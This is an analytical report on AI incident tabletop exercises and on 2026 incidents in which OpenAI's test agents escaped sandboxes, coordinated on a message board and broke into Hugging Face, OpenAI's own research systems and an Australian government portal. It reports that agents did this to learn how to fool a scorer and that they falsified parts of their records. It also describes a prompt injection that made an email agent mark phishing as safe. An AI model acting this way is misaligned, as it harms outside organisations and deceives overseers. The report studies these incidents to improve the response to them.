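In *Thoughts*, the blogger josephtlucas praised how CISA ran the session and wanted more like it, but thought "information sharing" was too broad a problem to solve all at once. He suggested asking what each organisation lacks and what would persuade the others to provide it. This seems right, because the obstacles differ a lot from case to case and a general promise to share information doesn't remove them. A lab may hesitate to hand over an agent's logs because they show how its model works, and a hospital because its logs contain patients' names.

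### How the scenario works

Organisers normally keep tabletop scenarios private, as Axios noted, but CISA has published this one. WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* describes three modules, each with injects, discussion questions and the outcomes the organisers hoped discussion would reach. The analyst at WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, encouraged members to use the scenario in their own exercises.

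Washington Technology's *CISA conducts AI-driven cyber tabletop exercise with government and industry* (2024) describes a scenario in which hackers get around an AI agent that an organisation has customised to defend its email system. The organisers kept some of the government players out at first. This is a good design choice because, in a real incident, an agency usually knows nothing until a company decides to call. If all the players learned of the incident together, nobody would have to make that decision.

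CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes a tabletop discussion meant to explore what information the parties could share about an incident involving an AI system, how companies would respond as it developed over several stages, and where industry and government plans needed work. CISA also wanted to learn what each side needed from the other and could offer in return.

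A water utility could run a session on the same pattern, as illustrated below. The three-part structure, the defeated email agent and the late arrival of government come from CISA's exercise. The other details and the questions are examples.

Module 1, "Something looks wrong," begins on a Monday morning, when an employee reports an email that asks for her password. The AI agent had marked it as safe. By noon the security team has found eleven more. The facilitator asks the players whether this is an AI incident or an ordinary filter missing a few bad messages, and who in the utility could tell the difference. The facilitator also asks whether they would call the company that supplies the underlying model, and whether they would call CISA yet. Ideally, the players name someone to make those calls and set a rule for when to make them. Players often answer, "We would monitor the situation,"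 and the facilitator has to press them for something better.

In Module 2, the attack spreads. An analyst finds that the hackers' messages contained hidden instructions to mark them as safe, which the agent followed. One employee has given up her password, and someone is now inside the billing system. The facilitator asks whether the utility would switch off the agent and how staff would check thousands of emails without it. The government players join and ask for copies of the messages, some of which contain customers' addresses. The utility's lawyer has to say what it can send, and the players have to choose a colour under the Traffic Light Protocol.

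In Module 3, a bank and a group of hospitals report the same trick against agents built on the same model. The model's supplier knows who its customers are, and CISA has contacts across the affected sectors, so each might reasonably expect the other to send the warning. The facilitator asks who will send it, by what time, and what instructions it will contain for hospitals. She also asks what evidence the utility would need before switching its own agent back on.

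The utility could rehearse most of the first two modules alone, but the third needs CISA and the supplier to take part. In a functional exercise on the same scenario, staff would draft the warning, clear it with lawyers and send it to a simulated hospital while an evaluator timed them.

### Incidents outside the definition

CISA's definition of an AI incident covers only security threats, so the exercise left out cases where a medical model recommends the wrong dose while working as built, or a hospital program ranks patients unfairly. It also left out phishing emails written with a chatbot, at least until they lead to a break-in.

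These exclusions matter because many AI incidents are accidents. In-Q-Tel analysed 169 AI incidents that became public between 1988 and 2021 and found that 95% were unintentional, meaning that no attacker was involved. The figure predates today's agents and probably undercounts attacks, because victims often keep quiet about them or never notice. But even if the true share of accidents were much lower, an exercise that always begins with hackers would leave out a large part of the problem.

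Who needs to take part depends on whether the incident was an attack. When hackers attack an email agent, the FBI looks for them, and the victim and the supplier are on the same side. If a hospital's model gives wrong doses without any attack, there may be nobody for the FBI to find. The supplier might dispute that its model is at fault, and the hospital would need a health regulator more than the NSA.

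A scenario that starts with hackers also can't cover a control incident, in which no attacker instructs the AI. Participants at NIST's May 2026 workshop discussed tabletop exercises on agent failures, which would start to address such incidents, but CISA lists only the two exercises from 2024 in its AI series.

### The second tabletop

CISA held the second exercise in September 2024 at the San Francisco offices of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models. The scenario was an AI security incident in financial services. By then CISA had a draft of the playbook, and it tested the draft with AI companies and with operators of critical infrastructure that were adding AI to their systems.

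This was a better test than the first in two ways. The players had a text, so they could find instructions that nobody would follow. Some players also came from organisations that would suffer if an AI system failed. A bank's security chief can say that she would have to stop payments within the hour, which a software vendor could only guess.

It is hard to judge how much the exercise improved the playbook. CISA has published the first exercise's scenario on its page for the series, but not the second's. A finished playbook also leaves out the mistakes that prompted its corrections. An after-action report would be more useful to a hospital or state agency that wanted to avoid the same mistakes.

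FS-ISAC (2024), the body through which financial companies share security information, invited members to a half-day tabletop exercise on 27 October 2024. In its scenario, an attacker uses deepfakes and trading algorithms to make the public doubt that the financial sector is sound. The invitation was open to staff who work on AI, investment liquidity and brand reputation. A bank run that starts with a fake video would need a different response than a faulty model would, because there may be no AI system that the bank or its suppliers can switch off.

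### RAND's "Day After" games

RAND's series of games takes place at a higher level of government and deals with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term that roughly means AI able to do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and reports on four games about AI agents out of control. The researchers expect US policy on AGI to develop more through crises than through laws made in advance, and they use the games to find out what officials would wish they had prepared.

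Each game lasts two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to sixteen players act as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the national security adviser and chairs the meeting. The players are briefed on events set 12 to 18 months in the future, question an expert about them and discuss what to recommend.

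In the second turn the situation changes, usually for the worse. The players hear another briefing, revise their advice and then review their first decisions. Some groups also "backcast", working backwards from the crisis to find steps that could have prevented it or limited the damage. A notetaker records the discussion, and RAND's analysts search the notes for the judgments that decisions depended on, the capabilities players wanted, and the plans they wished had already been written.

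The short format lets RAND repeat a scenario with many groups. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* puts the total number of simulations in the hundreds, so the published reports cover a small part of the work. But two hours of discussion among people playing cabinet members can't test whether anyone below them could carry out their orders.

### Robot Insurgency: AI agents out of control

In the first turn of this scenario, a cyberattack has hit self-driving cars, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants, killing 26 people in Los Angeles and causing disruption across the country. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in game time, the players learn that the attackers are autonomous AI agents that have spread through computer systems around the world and started to take over factories. The agents don't communicate,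 and their goals are unknown.

RAND ran the scenario four times over two months from spring 2025, with 50 players in all. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, 15 of them junior. All 11 players in the fourth game had worked in government, but the third game had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. RAND's findings about what came up "in all exercises" therefore combine the views of experienced officials with those of people who had never sat in such a meeting.

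In every game, the players' advice depended on who they thought was behind the attack. If they thought it was China, they saw an act of war and wanted to deter a move against Taiwan. If they thought it was terrorists, they wanted an international coalition, preferably including China. If they thought it was a rogue AI agent, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks before the agent spread. A wrong guess on the first day would be very damaging, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation in the same week.

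Attribution was important partly because RAND designed the exercise to raise it, by withholding the attacker's identity in the first turn and asking the players to consider it. It is more informative that the best responses to different attackers were incompatible.

The players also identified steps worth taking whoever was to blame, which Smith and colleagues call "no-regret" options. They would strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and prepare to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. A joint plan should start with steps like these, because a hospital that has lost its water supply, for example, must do much the same things whether a foreign army or a faulty AI agent caused the loss.

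Players wanted a fast technical way to find an agent's origin or owner, and to tell an accident from an attack. In some real cases a lab could supply this information, as OpenAI eventually did after the breach of the Australian Medicare portal. A government could spend heavily on tracing tools and still lose weeks because a lab had not been in touch.

Players in all four games wanted to disconnect infected machines and vulnerable infrastructure but found they didn't know how. They had no list of which robots and control systems were in use or which were most at risk, so they relied instead on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical infrastructure sectors. They also expected to need the manufacturers' cooperation, which is harder to get for imported machines.

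Some players suggested building a physical off switch into each machine, because an agent that controls the software could ignore a command sent over the network. Two groups raised security and civil rights concerns. A switch that lets the government stop every delivery robot in a city would also attract hostile hackers, and people might reasonably object to giving any government that power.

The players wanted to be able to examine a captured copy of the rogue model quickly, but many noted that most people with the skills to do so work for private companies. They discussed building the capability inside government or setting up a rapid partnership with the labs, but did not settle on either. They also saw that the government would depend on the owners of affected networks to learn what the agents were doing. A hospital or a state agency would have the same dependencies, and less influence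 over the lab than the White House has.

The games could not test such a partnership. RAND invited officials from the Defense, State, Treasury and Commerce Departments and the intelligence agencies, and recruited outside analysts from universities and think tanks. Smith and colleagues list no lab or health department among those invited. The players therefore assumed that a lab would help, and nobody was there to explain what its lawyers would allow or how long it would take to find the right engineers.

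Several other findings came from only some of the groups. According to the report, only one of the four groups pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks that everyone else planned to use for coordination. That is a basic problem for any virtual operations centre, and the fact that most groups didn't raise it is a good argument for running a scenario more than once.

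Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some players wanted civilians to help, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines. Others feared that people would smash equipment that responders needed. The groups agreed that the government should prepare its messages in advance but not on what to ask people to do.

Players in the games asked for many capabilities, including backup systems for finance, food and health care, a private channel to China, and weapons to use against the agents. Their ideas for weapons ranged from isolating one infected data centre to setting off an electromagnetic pulse, which can disable electronics over a wide area. These requests show what worried the players, but they are weak evidence that the capabilities would work. RAND plans to test some of them by giving future players tools such as rapid attribution and seeing whether their decisions improve, which would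 be a much stronger design.

### Societal Warfare: attacks on AI companies

RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on the Societal Warfare scenario covers seven two-hour games between June 2025 and April 2026. The players included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers, again in the roles of the president's security advisers. In this scenario, China runs an online campaign that exploits Americans' anger about jobs lost to AI and their fears about its safety. The campaign leads to physical attacks on AI infrastructure, but no AI system has failed.

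The lab is one of the victims here, which reverses its usual place in an AI incident. A company whose data centre is on fire needs the police, the fire service and the power company. The lab would still have useful information, such as which of its services hospitals depend on and how long it could run them from another site. An operations centre would need that information in both kinds of crisis, so it could use the same telephone numbers and liaison arrangements for both.

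Attribution was slow again, this time because the players struggled to tell genuine protest from foreign influence, and to separate both from the accompanying cyber intrusions and physical attacks. The Chinese messages worked in the game because many people already distrusted the government and AI companies. Correcting false claims would not remove that distrust, so it would help less than the players might have hoped.

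RAND found that state and local officials may have to respond to such a campaign first, without clear communication from federal agencies or enough knowledge of the AI systems involved. For example, a county sheriff facing a crowd outside a data centre might not know whether the building serves chatbots or a hospital network, or whether federal officials consider the crowd part of a foreign operation. RAND recommends naming a clear lead for campaigns that cross state lines and forming partnerships with AI developers before a crisis.

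The recommendation is sensible, but the evidence for it is indirect. RAND mentions no serving state or local officials among the players, so the gap is what people in federal roles foresaw. A state emergency manager might have said that it is smaller than they feared, because her operations centre already includes federal liaison officers, or that it is worse. A version of the exercise with a second table of state officials, who receive only what players at the first table choose to send them, would test the link directly.

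### What the labs rehearse on their own

On 9 October 2026, Axios reported that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event (carried by Ya Libnan as *AI companies plot "the day after"*, 2026). The executives thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. It might begin with a swarm of agents escaping from a lab's internal tests or with a criminal finding a new use for a public model. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

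OpenAI confirmed only that it holds "preparedness exercises" in which teams discuss and work through a range of scenarios, and said it doesn't regard the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. NDTV and the Tom's Hardware article *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* both relied on Axios for the story and OpenAI's statement, so neither independently confirms the rest of the story.

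From OpenAI's description, these exercises are tabletops or something close to them. The statement doesn't mention outside players, drills or how often the exercises take place, and it doesn't say whether anyone has practised stopping an agent. Stopping an agent needs practice as well as discussion. Tom's Hardware mentions a startup that had to pause its testing after a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent.

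The planning that Axios described included thinking through worst cases, but it focused mainly on quickly educating members of Congress. The executives assume that after a disaster voters will turn further against AI and Democrats, strengthened by the midterm elections, will try to restrict it quickly. They see no chance of passing regulation now and want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster.

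This work has some public value because a better-informed Congress could make better decisions in a crisis. It is also lobbying, and it would not help a town that had lost its water supply. The labs may well have other plans for containment and repair that they didn't describe to a reporter, but the public has no evidence that any lab has rehearsed with a hospital, a utility or a state emergency office.

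### Military exercises and war games

The US Army has also held exercises with AI executives, who take part because their companies make a tool the Army wants to use in a conflict. Such an exercise may show how quickly a company could help the military against an enemy, but it doesn't prepare the company to stop its own model from harming the public.

A tabletop exercise for members of Congress in July 2026 had a similar limit. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the lawmakers considered how to respond to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure during a crisis over Taiwan. AI made the attacks more capable, but they still came from a known adversary with a known aim. Much of the work of restoring power or water would be the same after an AI failure, but the decisions about deterrence and retaliation would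 not carry over. A lab also could not learn from either game whom to warn.

### Games for a single organisation

In-Q-Tel has a much smaller format called HAIWIRE, a 60-minute role-play about the failure of a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. One scenario involves bias in a tool for spotting faked videos. In-Q-Tel defines an AI incident as undesirable or unexpected behaviour by an AI system that harms or could harm people or property, so the game can cover many of the failures that CISA's definition leaves out.

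In-Q-Tel also advises organisations to write a short-term containment plan for every AI system before they start using it. Understanding why a system has gone wrong can take weeks, and the plan sets out what to do with it in the meantime. For a hospital's prescribing tool, it might specify that pharmacists must check every dose by hand, and who can give that order. An hour-long game can show whether the staff on duty have heard of the plan, but not whether there are enough pharmacists to carry it out for three weeks.

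Larger games could use AI to make the scenario less predictable. *Snow Globe* (2025), an article on the CIA's website, describes In-Q-Tel's tool for running war games with AI models. The company has also used the tool for AI incident scenarios. It can run a whole game many times without human players. In games with human players, it can play an ally or an adversary and write new injects in response to the players' decisions. This would suit a scenario in which an agent reacts to attempts to stop it, since a fixed script can't cover everything the players will try.

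The same tool could play the part of a lab that declines to take part, though a fluent AI model might make a guess about the lab's behaviour more convincing than it should be. The fully automated games may reveal weak points in a plan, but duty managers can't learn anything from them.

### Who was missing

The table compares published accounts of the exercises closest to a joint response. "None named" does not mean none were present, because some of the lists are incomplete.

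| Exercise | AI developers | Operators of essential services | State and local officials | Health agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, June 2024 | OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and others | None named, apart from technology companies | None named | None named |
| CISA, September 2024 | AI companies | Infrastructure operators adding AI to their systems | None named | None named |
| RAND, Robot Insurgency | None named | None named | None named | None named |
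| RAND, Societal Warfare | None named | None named | None named | None named |
| OpenAI's internal exercises | OpenAI's own teams | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |

All of these exercises were American, though foreign cyber agencies joined the first CISA tabletop. Players in RAND's Societal Warfare games thought the United States and its allies lacked good ways to respond together. The accounts therefore contain little about how a lab in California would work with, for example, a British hospital and the Department of Health and Social Care.

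Health agencies are the most serious absence, because both of RAND's scenarios lead to physical attacks, and in the first, 26 people have already been killed when play begins. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten other RAND exercises, with 119 participants, about an AI-generated virus, which is closer to health agencies' work. But health agencies already expect to lead the response to an outbreak. They are easier to forget when an incident starts in a data centre, and responders may then make decisions without knowing that they affect patients.

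In the Robot Insurgency games, players in every group wanted to cut critical infrastructure off from the attack, and they asked for more detail on the wider effects of emergency measures. Suppose they had ordered a city's water system offline to protect it. Dialysis clinics use large amounts of treated water for every patient, and most patients need treatment several times a week. A health official could have told the group how many clinics relied on that system and how long their patients could wait. The group could then have arranged tankers or moved the patients before shutting the system down.

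## How labs and agencies coordinated in the AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The breach was an unplanned test of how a lab and its victim find each other and whom else they call, which the exercises had mostly only discussed. Both companies later published timelines, so readers can compare what each knew on a given day.

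### Warnings inside OpenAI

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access, and left out some of the safeguards it uses in its public products to see the models' full capabilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, most of the trouble came through an internal server that the agents were allowed to install software from.

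On 12 May, during an earlier training run, an agent left a file on this server asking other agents for a document it needed. Other agents found the file and left their own, and the server became a message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a flaw that let them reach the internet through the server. At about that time, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden internet access, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

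On 27 June a monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the server to exchange notes and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

A week later the agents' traffic crashed the server. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it, so they took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and started to rebuild it. The next day they reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the server software. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and an agent was on the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

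The leaders of the 5 July response didn't know about the message board or how much it mattered, although colleagues had seen it in May and again in June. They treated the event as a server break-in and repaired the server. That would have been enough against an ordinary intruder, but the agents were still persistent and still had the same impossible tasks. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

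Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs. Joint exercises are meant to solve a similar problem, in which people at different organizations each have part of the information, but here those people all worked for OpenAI. A drill involving its research and security teams might have exposed the problem without any outside agency.

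### The attack

METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later examined the agents' messages and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and that about 1,200 of them found a new message board. Those 1,200 sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

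On 9 July agents took over an application that somebody had left unprotected on Modal, a cloud computing platform, and used it as a base. The next day an agent found working access tokens for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them on the board. At 04:38 on 11 July, the agents obtained some of Hugging Face's own secrets from one of its servers for the first time. By 16:07 an agent was running commands on Hugging Face's servers, and less than 13 hours later the agents had administrator access to several clusters of machines.

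The agents went on collecting passwords and copying source code until Monday, 13 July. Their last action came at 14:14, after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Hugging Face dates the attack from 9 July, when the agents set up their base at Modal, while OpenAI dates the compromise from 11 July, when the agents got into Hugging Face's own systems.

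OpenAI first said that the agents wanted to steal test solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The difference mattered little to Hugging Face during the attack, but it suggests that responders should treat a lab's first explanation of an agent's motive as provisional.

noze reports that Hugging Face's security tools produced warnings during the attack, but that the company did not connect them or raise their priority as it should have. OpenAI's timeline lists no OpenAI alert between 5 and 19 July. A direct telephone line between the two companies would not have helped that weekend, because OpenAI didn't know that its agents had got out and Hugging Face didn't know whose agents they were.

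### A week to identify the source

Hugging Face announced the breach on Thursday 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the company had closed the flaws the attacker used, begun replacing credentials and notified law enforcement. The company knew that the attacker was a system of autonomous agents but not which model powered them. It suggested either a commercial model that somebody had tricked into breaking its rules or a freely available one with no restrictions, but did not suggest that the attack came from a lab's own test.

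At least one clue pointed to a lab's test agents. According to Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed to hold challenges and solutions for ExploitGym and a related test. An intruder that searches customers' files only for test answers is quite likely to be taking the test. Hugging Face published this detail on 27 July and may not have seen the pattern by 16 July. An earlier tabletop exercise that included a lab's test agents among the suspects might have helped someone see it sooner.

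Hugging Face also had to change AI models in the middle of its investigation. It wanted to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the first commercial models it tried refused much of the work because the logs were full of attack commands. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identified these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders wider access to its models. A hospital that plans to analyse an attack with a commercial model could discover the same problem in an afternoon's drill with realistic logs.

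On Friday 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. By 20 July at the latest, Hugging Face's investigators had found the address of OpenAI's package server in their evidence. If they already had it on the 17th, asking OpenAI about it might have solved the case.

At 12:03 on Sunday 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual use of credentials linked to the package server. Nobody yet connected the alert with Hugging Face. Agents were breaking into OpenAI's own research systems, some using keys that earlier agents had left. They gained access to 956 stored secrets at 14:43, took control of an underlying machine at 15:59 and created an administrator account at 16:48. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

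OpenAI discovered that it was the source of the attack on Hugging Face when it asked for help with what looked like a separate problem. While cleaning up on 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them, and it also recognised OpenAI's server address and an outside account where the agents had stored files. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights this exchange, which OpenAI had described at the Black Hat security conference.

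OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its agents were probably responsible, and announced this publicly on 21 July. The attacker had gone unidentified for about a week, according to Reuters' sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community*. Once the companies compared evidence, they identified the likely source in less than a day.

### Stopping the model

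On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, but it took longer to stop the models. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with the main model's family was shut down and its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) were locked away. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives on 25 July. On 29 July it found one more version, which had little traffic, and shut it down too.

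This took ten days from the alert, at a company that had strong reasons to hurry and full control of the machines. When a lab promises in a tabletop exercise to shut down an agent quickly, planners should ask exactly what it would shut down. Stopping a single evaluation, stopping every copy of one model and stopping every related model are very different jobs, and the lab may not have a complete list of the copies.

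### Who was missing

Neither company's account names a public agency that helped connect the two investigations. Hugging Face reported the breach to law enforcement, and Reuters reported that this included the FBI. Forlini could not establish whether or when that had happened, and the FBI declined to comment. OpenAI's account of its initial response names CrowdStrike (a security company), METR, Redwood Research, Hugging Face and JFrog as partners, along with outside lawyers, but no government body. OpenAI may have told someone in government, but there is no public sign that any agency had both companies' evidence before 20 July.

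CISA might have been able to help if Hugging Face had sent it the list of addresses and accounts on 13 or 14 July. CISA could have passed the list to the large labs and asked whether anyone recognised an entry. The contact list from its 2024 exercise was made for this kind of call. But the call would have helped only if someone at OpenAI had searched the company's own research network for the addresses, not just checked whether outsiders had attacked it.

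The victim needs an engineer who can stop the agents, and the police are a poor substitute. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent. Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the US anti-hacking law, and compared the case with the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that got out of its creator's control. The risk of prosecution gives a lab's lawyers another reason to vet calls to victims, so a joint plan should specify in advance what engineers can say without approval.

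Schneier also suggested that the same breach by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. Between 16 and 21 July, the public could not rule out that a Chinese company's model was responsible. The players in RAND's games had shown how badly a wrong guess about the attacker could affect the response, and in this case a company already in contact with the victim could identify the attacker.

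The other affected organisations learned of the incident more slowly. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) updated its first announcement to disclose that agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few accounts during other evaluations. It was still notifying the services' owners. Modal publicly confirmed its connection to the incident the same day. The next day, Hugging Face amended its report to clarify that agents had broken into a customer's application on Modal, not Modal's platform. The companies could have avoided that correction by showing Modal a draft.

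### The outside investigation

METR and Redwood Research sent three researchers to OpenAI's offices for six days in total. They first arrived on 29 July, nine days after OpenAI identified its agents as the likely source, and planned to stay for two days. OpenAI invited them back twice, once to answer questions about how it had selected the data and once to provide a fuller set. They published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report.

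The researchers had access to about 1,300 complete records of what individual agents did and thought, far more than outsiders usually get. They found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the records, always on a small scale, so that a command in the record was not the one the agent had run. Responders who use such a record to tell a hospital which files an agent touched should therefore check it against the hospital's own logs. There was also so much data that the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

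OpenAI limited the investigation to events from 26 June to 13 July and excluded its own investigation process and planned fixes, which left out the part most relevant to a joint response. The researchers therefore did not examine why staff let the run continue on 27 June, or why it took until 20 July to identify the source. CrowdStrike helped to validate key findings, but OpenAI had hired it to assist OpenAI's lawyers. OpenAI is the main source for the dates of its internal decisions, although Hugging Face could have contradicted the dates of calls between the two companies.

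OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the METR report. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit that the risk of discouraging labs from inviting outsiders in influenced judgement calls in the drafting. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but investigators who need a lab's invitation to the next incident aren't fully independent.

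A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning*, wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. If labs won't agree, the commenter wanted a law to require it for incidents above a set severity. METR has itself called for deeper investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. METR also suggested that narrower initial investigations could give other parties basic facts sooner. These would suit responders better, because a hospital deciding whether to reconnect its systems can't wait five weeks for a root cause.

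### Other incidents and their delays

OpenAI's agents had also entered Services Australia's Medicare portal on 18 June, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The Australian government heard about it on 10 September. The table compares how long it took in three cases for the outsider who needed to know to find out, counted from the day the agents first broke in. The first row covers the takeover of OpenAI's own package server, where that outsider was the maker of the server's software.

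| Incident | Time to detect | Time to attribute | Time to notify the affected party | Time to notify government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package server, from 26 June | 1 day to the first alert, 9 days to find the takeover | 1 day to link the activity to ExploitGym | 10 days (JFrog) | None named |
| Hugging Face, from 11 July | Under 3 days for Hugging Face, 8 days for OpenAI | 9 days | 9 days | 5 days at most, by Hugging Face |
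| Services Australia, from 18 June | 84 days at most | 84 days at most | 84 days | 84 days, since the victim was a government agency |

OpenAI contacted JFrog within a day of the discovery that agents had taken over the server. Security teams routinely report flaws to software makers through familiar contacts and conventions, so nobody had to work out whom to call. There was no such routine for telling the victim of an AI agent, though OpenAI notified Hugging Face quickly once it had made the connection.

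The Australian figure is hard to interpret because it combines the time OpenAI took to notice the breach with the time it took to report it. By 20 July the company knew that its agents could leave their tests and attack strangers, which gave it a strong reason to search older records for other victims. It told the Australian government 52 days later. The search may have taken some of that time, since there were many agents and their records were very long.

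Anthropic also disclosed three breaches of outside organisations by its models. The Google and Meta cases arose at Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models. An outside evaluator adds another party to the response. It may hold the test records while the lab controls the model, and the victim may know neither of them. A joint plan should specify whether the evaluator or the lab contacts the victim.

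The false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police in July raised a different problem. Police receive a tip immediately, so the delay that matters is how long it takes somebody to withdraw it. They need a way to reach a person at the lab who can say whether a model sent the message and on what basis. A hospital would need the same if a model sent it a false warning about a patient.

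These cases are a selected sample. The Hugging Face breach became public because the victim noticed it, recognised that agents were behind it and chose to publish. A smaller organisation might have noticed nothing, or might have blamed an ordinary hacker and kept quiet. Labs also find more cases when they search harder, so a lab with a long list of disclosures may simply have better records. Delays in undisclosed cases are probably longer, and some victims may never find out.

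### What the companies changed

OpenAI has expanded its use of automated monitors that read its agents' reasoning and actions. The monitors should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically when nobody answers, and a tool to stop every evaluation of a given type at once.

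The pause rule would have made a large difference on two dates. On 27 June the alert was genuine, so staff would have had to pause the run two weeks before agents entered Hugging Face. On 19 July, a page at 12:03 followed by a half-hour check would have led staff to pause the run at about 12:35, roughly two hours before agents gained access to the stored secrets. But both alerts came from an ordinary security tool, so the rule would help only if OpenAI applies it to that tool's alerts too.

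OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That is plausible, but it is weak evidence about the next incident, because OpenAI had used hindsight to improve the monitors in its review so that they would catch the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. A better test would use behaviour that the monitors' designers haven't seen, on a night when the staff don't expect a test.

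OpenAI is also defining severity levels for misbehaviour by its models and clarifying who can pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart. The published incident response plan also covers notifying affected parties "where appropriate", but it sets no deadline for this and includes no exercise with outsiders. Nearly all of the changes concern the lab's own staff and systems.

Hugging Face improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Anthropic halted evaluations after its breaches. Halting is the safest immediate step, but a lab that stops testing learns less about what its next model can do, so it needs a clear condition for starting again. A post-mortem for heads of security, which one of its authors described on the SANS website, recommends that every agent have a named human owner and that companies decide in advance who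 can shut it down. It leaves liability and reporting deadlines open.

The researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right, OpenAI's internal changes may reduce escapes, but other organisations still need to prepare for them.

Parliamentary and regulatory inquiries have followed the incidents. Those that can compel evidence could examine what the METR investigation had to leave out, including who at a lab knew of a breach and when. They would help responders most by publishing those times in enough detail for other organisations to base exercises on them.

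### Which delays a joint drill could have shortened

Most of the delay before the attack came from decisions inside OpenAI. The May observation didn't reach the right people, staff let the June run continue, and the company restarted its evaluations two days after finding that agents had taken over a server. Hugging Face could not have influenced any of this. A joint drill might have helped indirectly, by making OpenAI's staff think about who outside the company could be hurt if they let a run continue.

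During the attack, from 11 to 13 July, the problem was detection. A shared operations centre can only pool what its members have noticed, and OpenAI had noticed nothing. Hugging Face would have gained more from someone who could connect its own alerts on a Saturday than from a shared centre. The alerts at OpenAI on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also came at weekends, so weekends are a good time to hold no-notice drills.

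Coordination could have made a difference in the week after the attack. A centre that collected technical evidence from Hugging Face and sent it to the labs might have found the source several days earlier. Even without a centre, routinely exchanging evidence might have allowed the 17 July enquiry to identify the source. OpenAI could then have stopped the evaluation before agents broke into its own research systems on 19 July.

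A faster answer would have helped Hugging Face less, because it had already shut the agents out, partly through luck. If the agents had still been inside a hospital's systems, the hospital would not have known for a week to call the people at OpenAI who could stop them.

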